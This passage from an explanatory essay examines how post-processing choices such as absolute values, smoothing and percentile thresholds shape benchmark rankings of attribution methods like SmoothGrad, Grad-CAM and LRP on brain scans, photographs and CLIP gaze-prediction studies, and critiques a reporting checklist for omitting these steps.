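3. They divided the map by its 99th percentile.
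4. They set all values below the 99th percentile to zero.

The study calls the last step a "cutoff", which must mean removing the low values rather than capping the highest ones, because the study describes the higher thresholds as keeping only the most prominent attributions.

The main metric is the share of the map's total value that falls inside the correct region. Dividing by the 99th percentile can't change this share, but the other three steps can. The threshold is also less strict than it sounds. If the percentile is computed over the full scan volume of 182 × 218 × 182 mm, the top 1 per cent is about 72 cubic centimetres, many times the size of the caudate.

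SmoothGrad did best. In eight tasks, it placed the correct region among its three highest-scoring regions in at least 99 per cent of scans. Grad-CAM's success rate ranged from 84 per cent for the caudate to zero for two other regions. A common version of LRP highlighted unrelated areas in 22 to 98 per cent of scans, depending on the task, compared with 0 to 22 per cent for SmoothGrad.

Absolute values are unlikely to explain LRP's errors, because a version of LRP that followed only positive contributions below the network's final layer made about as many errors.

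Grad-CAM's failures are harder to interpret, because its ReLU conflicts with the study's reason for taking absolute values. If a small caudate lowers the predicted volume, the Grad-CAM map's cells over the caudate may be negative. The ReLU sets them to zero, and taking absolute values can't restore them. SmoothGrad has no such step. The researchers blame Grad-CAM's coarse maps and its design for natural images, but they would need to remove the ReLU to rule out this simpler explanation. The ReLU may put Grad-CAM at a disadvantage in this benchmark, although it gave the method an advantage in the photograph example.

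### A different rule for photographs

The same study tested the methods on 7,769 ImageNet photographs. The ranking reversed, with Grad-CAM and LRP doing well and SmoothGrad less well. The researchers concluded that methods designed for natural images don't transfer reliably to brain scans, but they had changed the post-processing along with the images.

| Step | Brain scans | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
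| Sign | absolute value | negative values set to zero |
| Smoothing | 4 mm | none listed |
| Threshold | 99th percentile | 95th percentile |

They dropped negative values from the photograph maps because an object's outline marks evidence for its class. That reasoning suits methods in which a value's sign shows whether it is evidence for or against the class. But SmoothGrad averages plain gradients, so dropping negative values could erase important objects, such as the dark ball on a bright background. SmoothGrad also loses the extra smoothing, which matters little to Grad-CAM because its maps are already smooth.

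Both changes could have hurt SmoothGrad more than Grad-CAM, so the reversal doesn't by itself show a difference between photographs and brain scans. Applying the brain-scan rule to the photographs would separate the two explanations. LRP's poor results on brain scans don't depend on this comparison.

### What happened when the rule varied

*Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* also tested the threshold in its rule, scoring the brain maps with no threshold and with thresholds at the 80th, 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles. The researchers chose the 99th because it gave the highest scores in nearly all cases. When they used the best threshold for each combination of task and method, the scores hardly changed and the ranking of methods stayed consistent.

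Nearly all the methods in that study did best with the same threshold, the 99th percentile, which supports using one threshold for all of them. Replacing it with the best threshold therefore couldn't change much, so the test doesn't show that the ranking would stay the same with a poorly chosen threshold. The test also kept the absolute value and the smoothing fixed, so it can't show whether those steps gave any method an advantage.

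The 99th percentile was also the highest threshold the researchers tried on brain scans, as the 95th was for photographs, so a higher one might have scored better. They didn't go higher on brain scans because the resulting maps were too sparse to interpret visually.

They varied the treatment of signs in a separate experiment. They compared attribution maps for 142 patients with multiple sclerosis and matched healthy people, using a network that estimates age from brain scans. LRP and Grad-CAM assigned more importance to the fluid-filled ventricles in the patients, while SmoothGrad and gradient × input assigned less. The main analysis kept only positive scores, but absolute values gave similar patterns, so the choice between these two rules doesn't explain why the methods disagreed. The correct attributions weren't known, so the experiment can't show which rule was more accurate.

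### Should each method have its own rule?

A common rule is most justified for scaling. Dividing each map by a positive number removes differences in units between methods without changing the ranking of pixels or the object's share of the total. A common rule also stops researchers from choosing whatever processing makes their own method look best.

The case for a single rule is weaker for signs, smoothing and thresholds, because these steps change the information in a map and the same settings can affect methods differently. Taking absolute values may suit a plain gradient but discard evidence from Integrated Gradients, and smoothing can help a noisy map but barely change a coarse one. BackX uses separate rules for each family of methods, which keeps the signs where they carry evidence but makes the families harder to compare.

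Another option is to tune the rule for each method on one set of images and compare the methods on another. Separate images are essential, and *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (Shankar, von der Malsburg and Padó, 2026) shows what can happen without them. The study used attribution maps to predict where people look while listening to a sentence. In the original experiment, people who heard "the boy will eat" looked at a cake before anyone mentioned it.

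The researchers used CLIP, a type of model that measures how well a text matches an image, and computed scores for each word and image patch. They tried several normalisations and kept the one that sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest to add up to 1, because it "works best". With this rule, all four models favoured the target object more after a verb like "eat" than after one like "move", by an average of 0.267.

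They chose the rule on the same 18 images they used to report the result, so the effect may be smaller on new images. If four rules were equally good and their errors independent, the highest-scoring one would on average score about one standard error too high. The rule can also make weak evidence look strong. If the cake scores 0.02 and every other patch is negative, the cake gets the entire total of 1. A better test would fix the rule in advance and compare the models' preferences on a second set of images.

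Tuning has drawbacks even when it uses separate images. A localisation test needs outlines for the tuning images as well as the test images. The best rule may also differ between metrics, as it did for FullGrad, so a method could need a different map for every test. Each result also reflects both the method and its processing, so it is harder to compare with results from other studies.

Computing time is a smaller obstacle, because researchers can apply many rules to the same raw maps. In the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, occlusion, which covers parts of the image one at a time, took 11 seconds per map. Computing its maps for 1,000 images and eight networks would take about a day, but researchers could then repeat a localisation test with another rule without computing new maps. Storing one signed score per pixel for all 90 combinations of method and network would take about 18 gigabytes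 at ordinary precision. Pixel-removal tests take more computation to repeat, because a new ranking means running the network on newly altered images.

Publishing scores under two or three rules chosen in advance would therefore be an easy alternative to tuning. If Grad-CAM led under both ReLU and absolute values, readers could trust its lead more. If the ranking of methods changed, they would know which step to examine.

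### What a reporting checklist covers

Readers need to know what a post-processing rule was to judge whether it was fair. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attribution methods. One item is for authors to state whether their maps are "signed, absolute-valued, normalized, clipped, smoothed, thresholded, aggregated, or recolored before visualization".

This covers most of the steps that affect a picture, but it doesn't mention enlargement or the order of the steps. It also refers only to visualisation, so a study could describe its figures fully and leave out how it processed the maps for its metrics. Another item calls for at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability, but doesn't mention the processing done before them.

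Sarpong and Commey recommend computing these measures with Quantus, a software library of evaluation metrics. Reproducing a score also requires knowing the post-processing rule and the metric's settings. Nishankar and colleagues, for example, used Quantus but applied their own rule to the maps and reduced the number of random sets for faithfulness correlation from the default of 100 to 20.

The checklist paper also proposes a procedure for investigating disagreements between methods. Researchers first check that the methods explain the same output, use the same kind of features and have comparable baselines, and then measure the approximation error. If all of these match, the disagreement counts as substantive. The procedure leaves out post-processing, so a difference between a signed map and an absolute one could count as substantive.

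The survey's example of a completed checklist has the same gap. It describes Integrated Gradients on a ResNet-50, including the baseline, the 200 integration steps and an insertion score of 0.74, but the entry for display and features is only "pixel-level attribution". Elsewhere, the survey describes the insertion test as adding features by the magnitude of their attribution, which suggests absolute values, but the example doesn't confirm this. Someone trying to reproduce the 0.74 would also have to guess how to combine the three colour channels.
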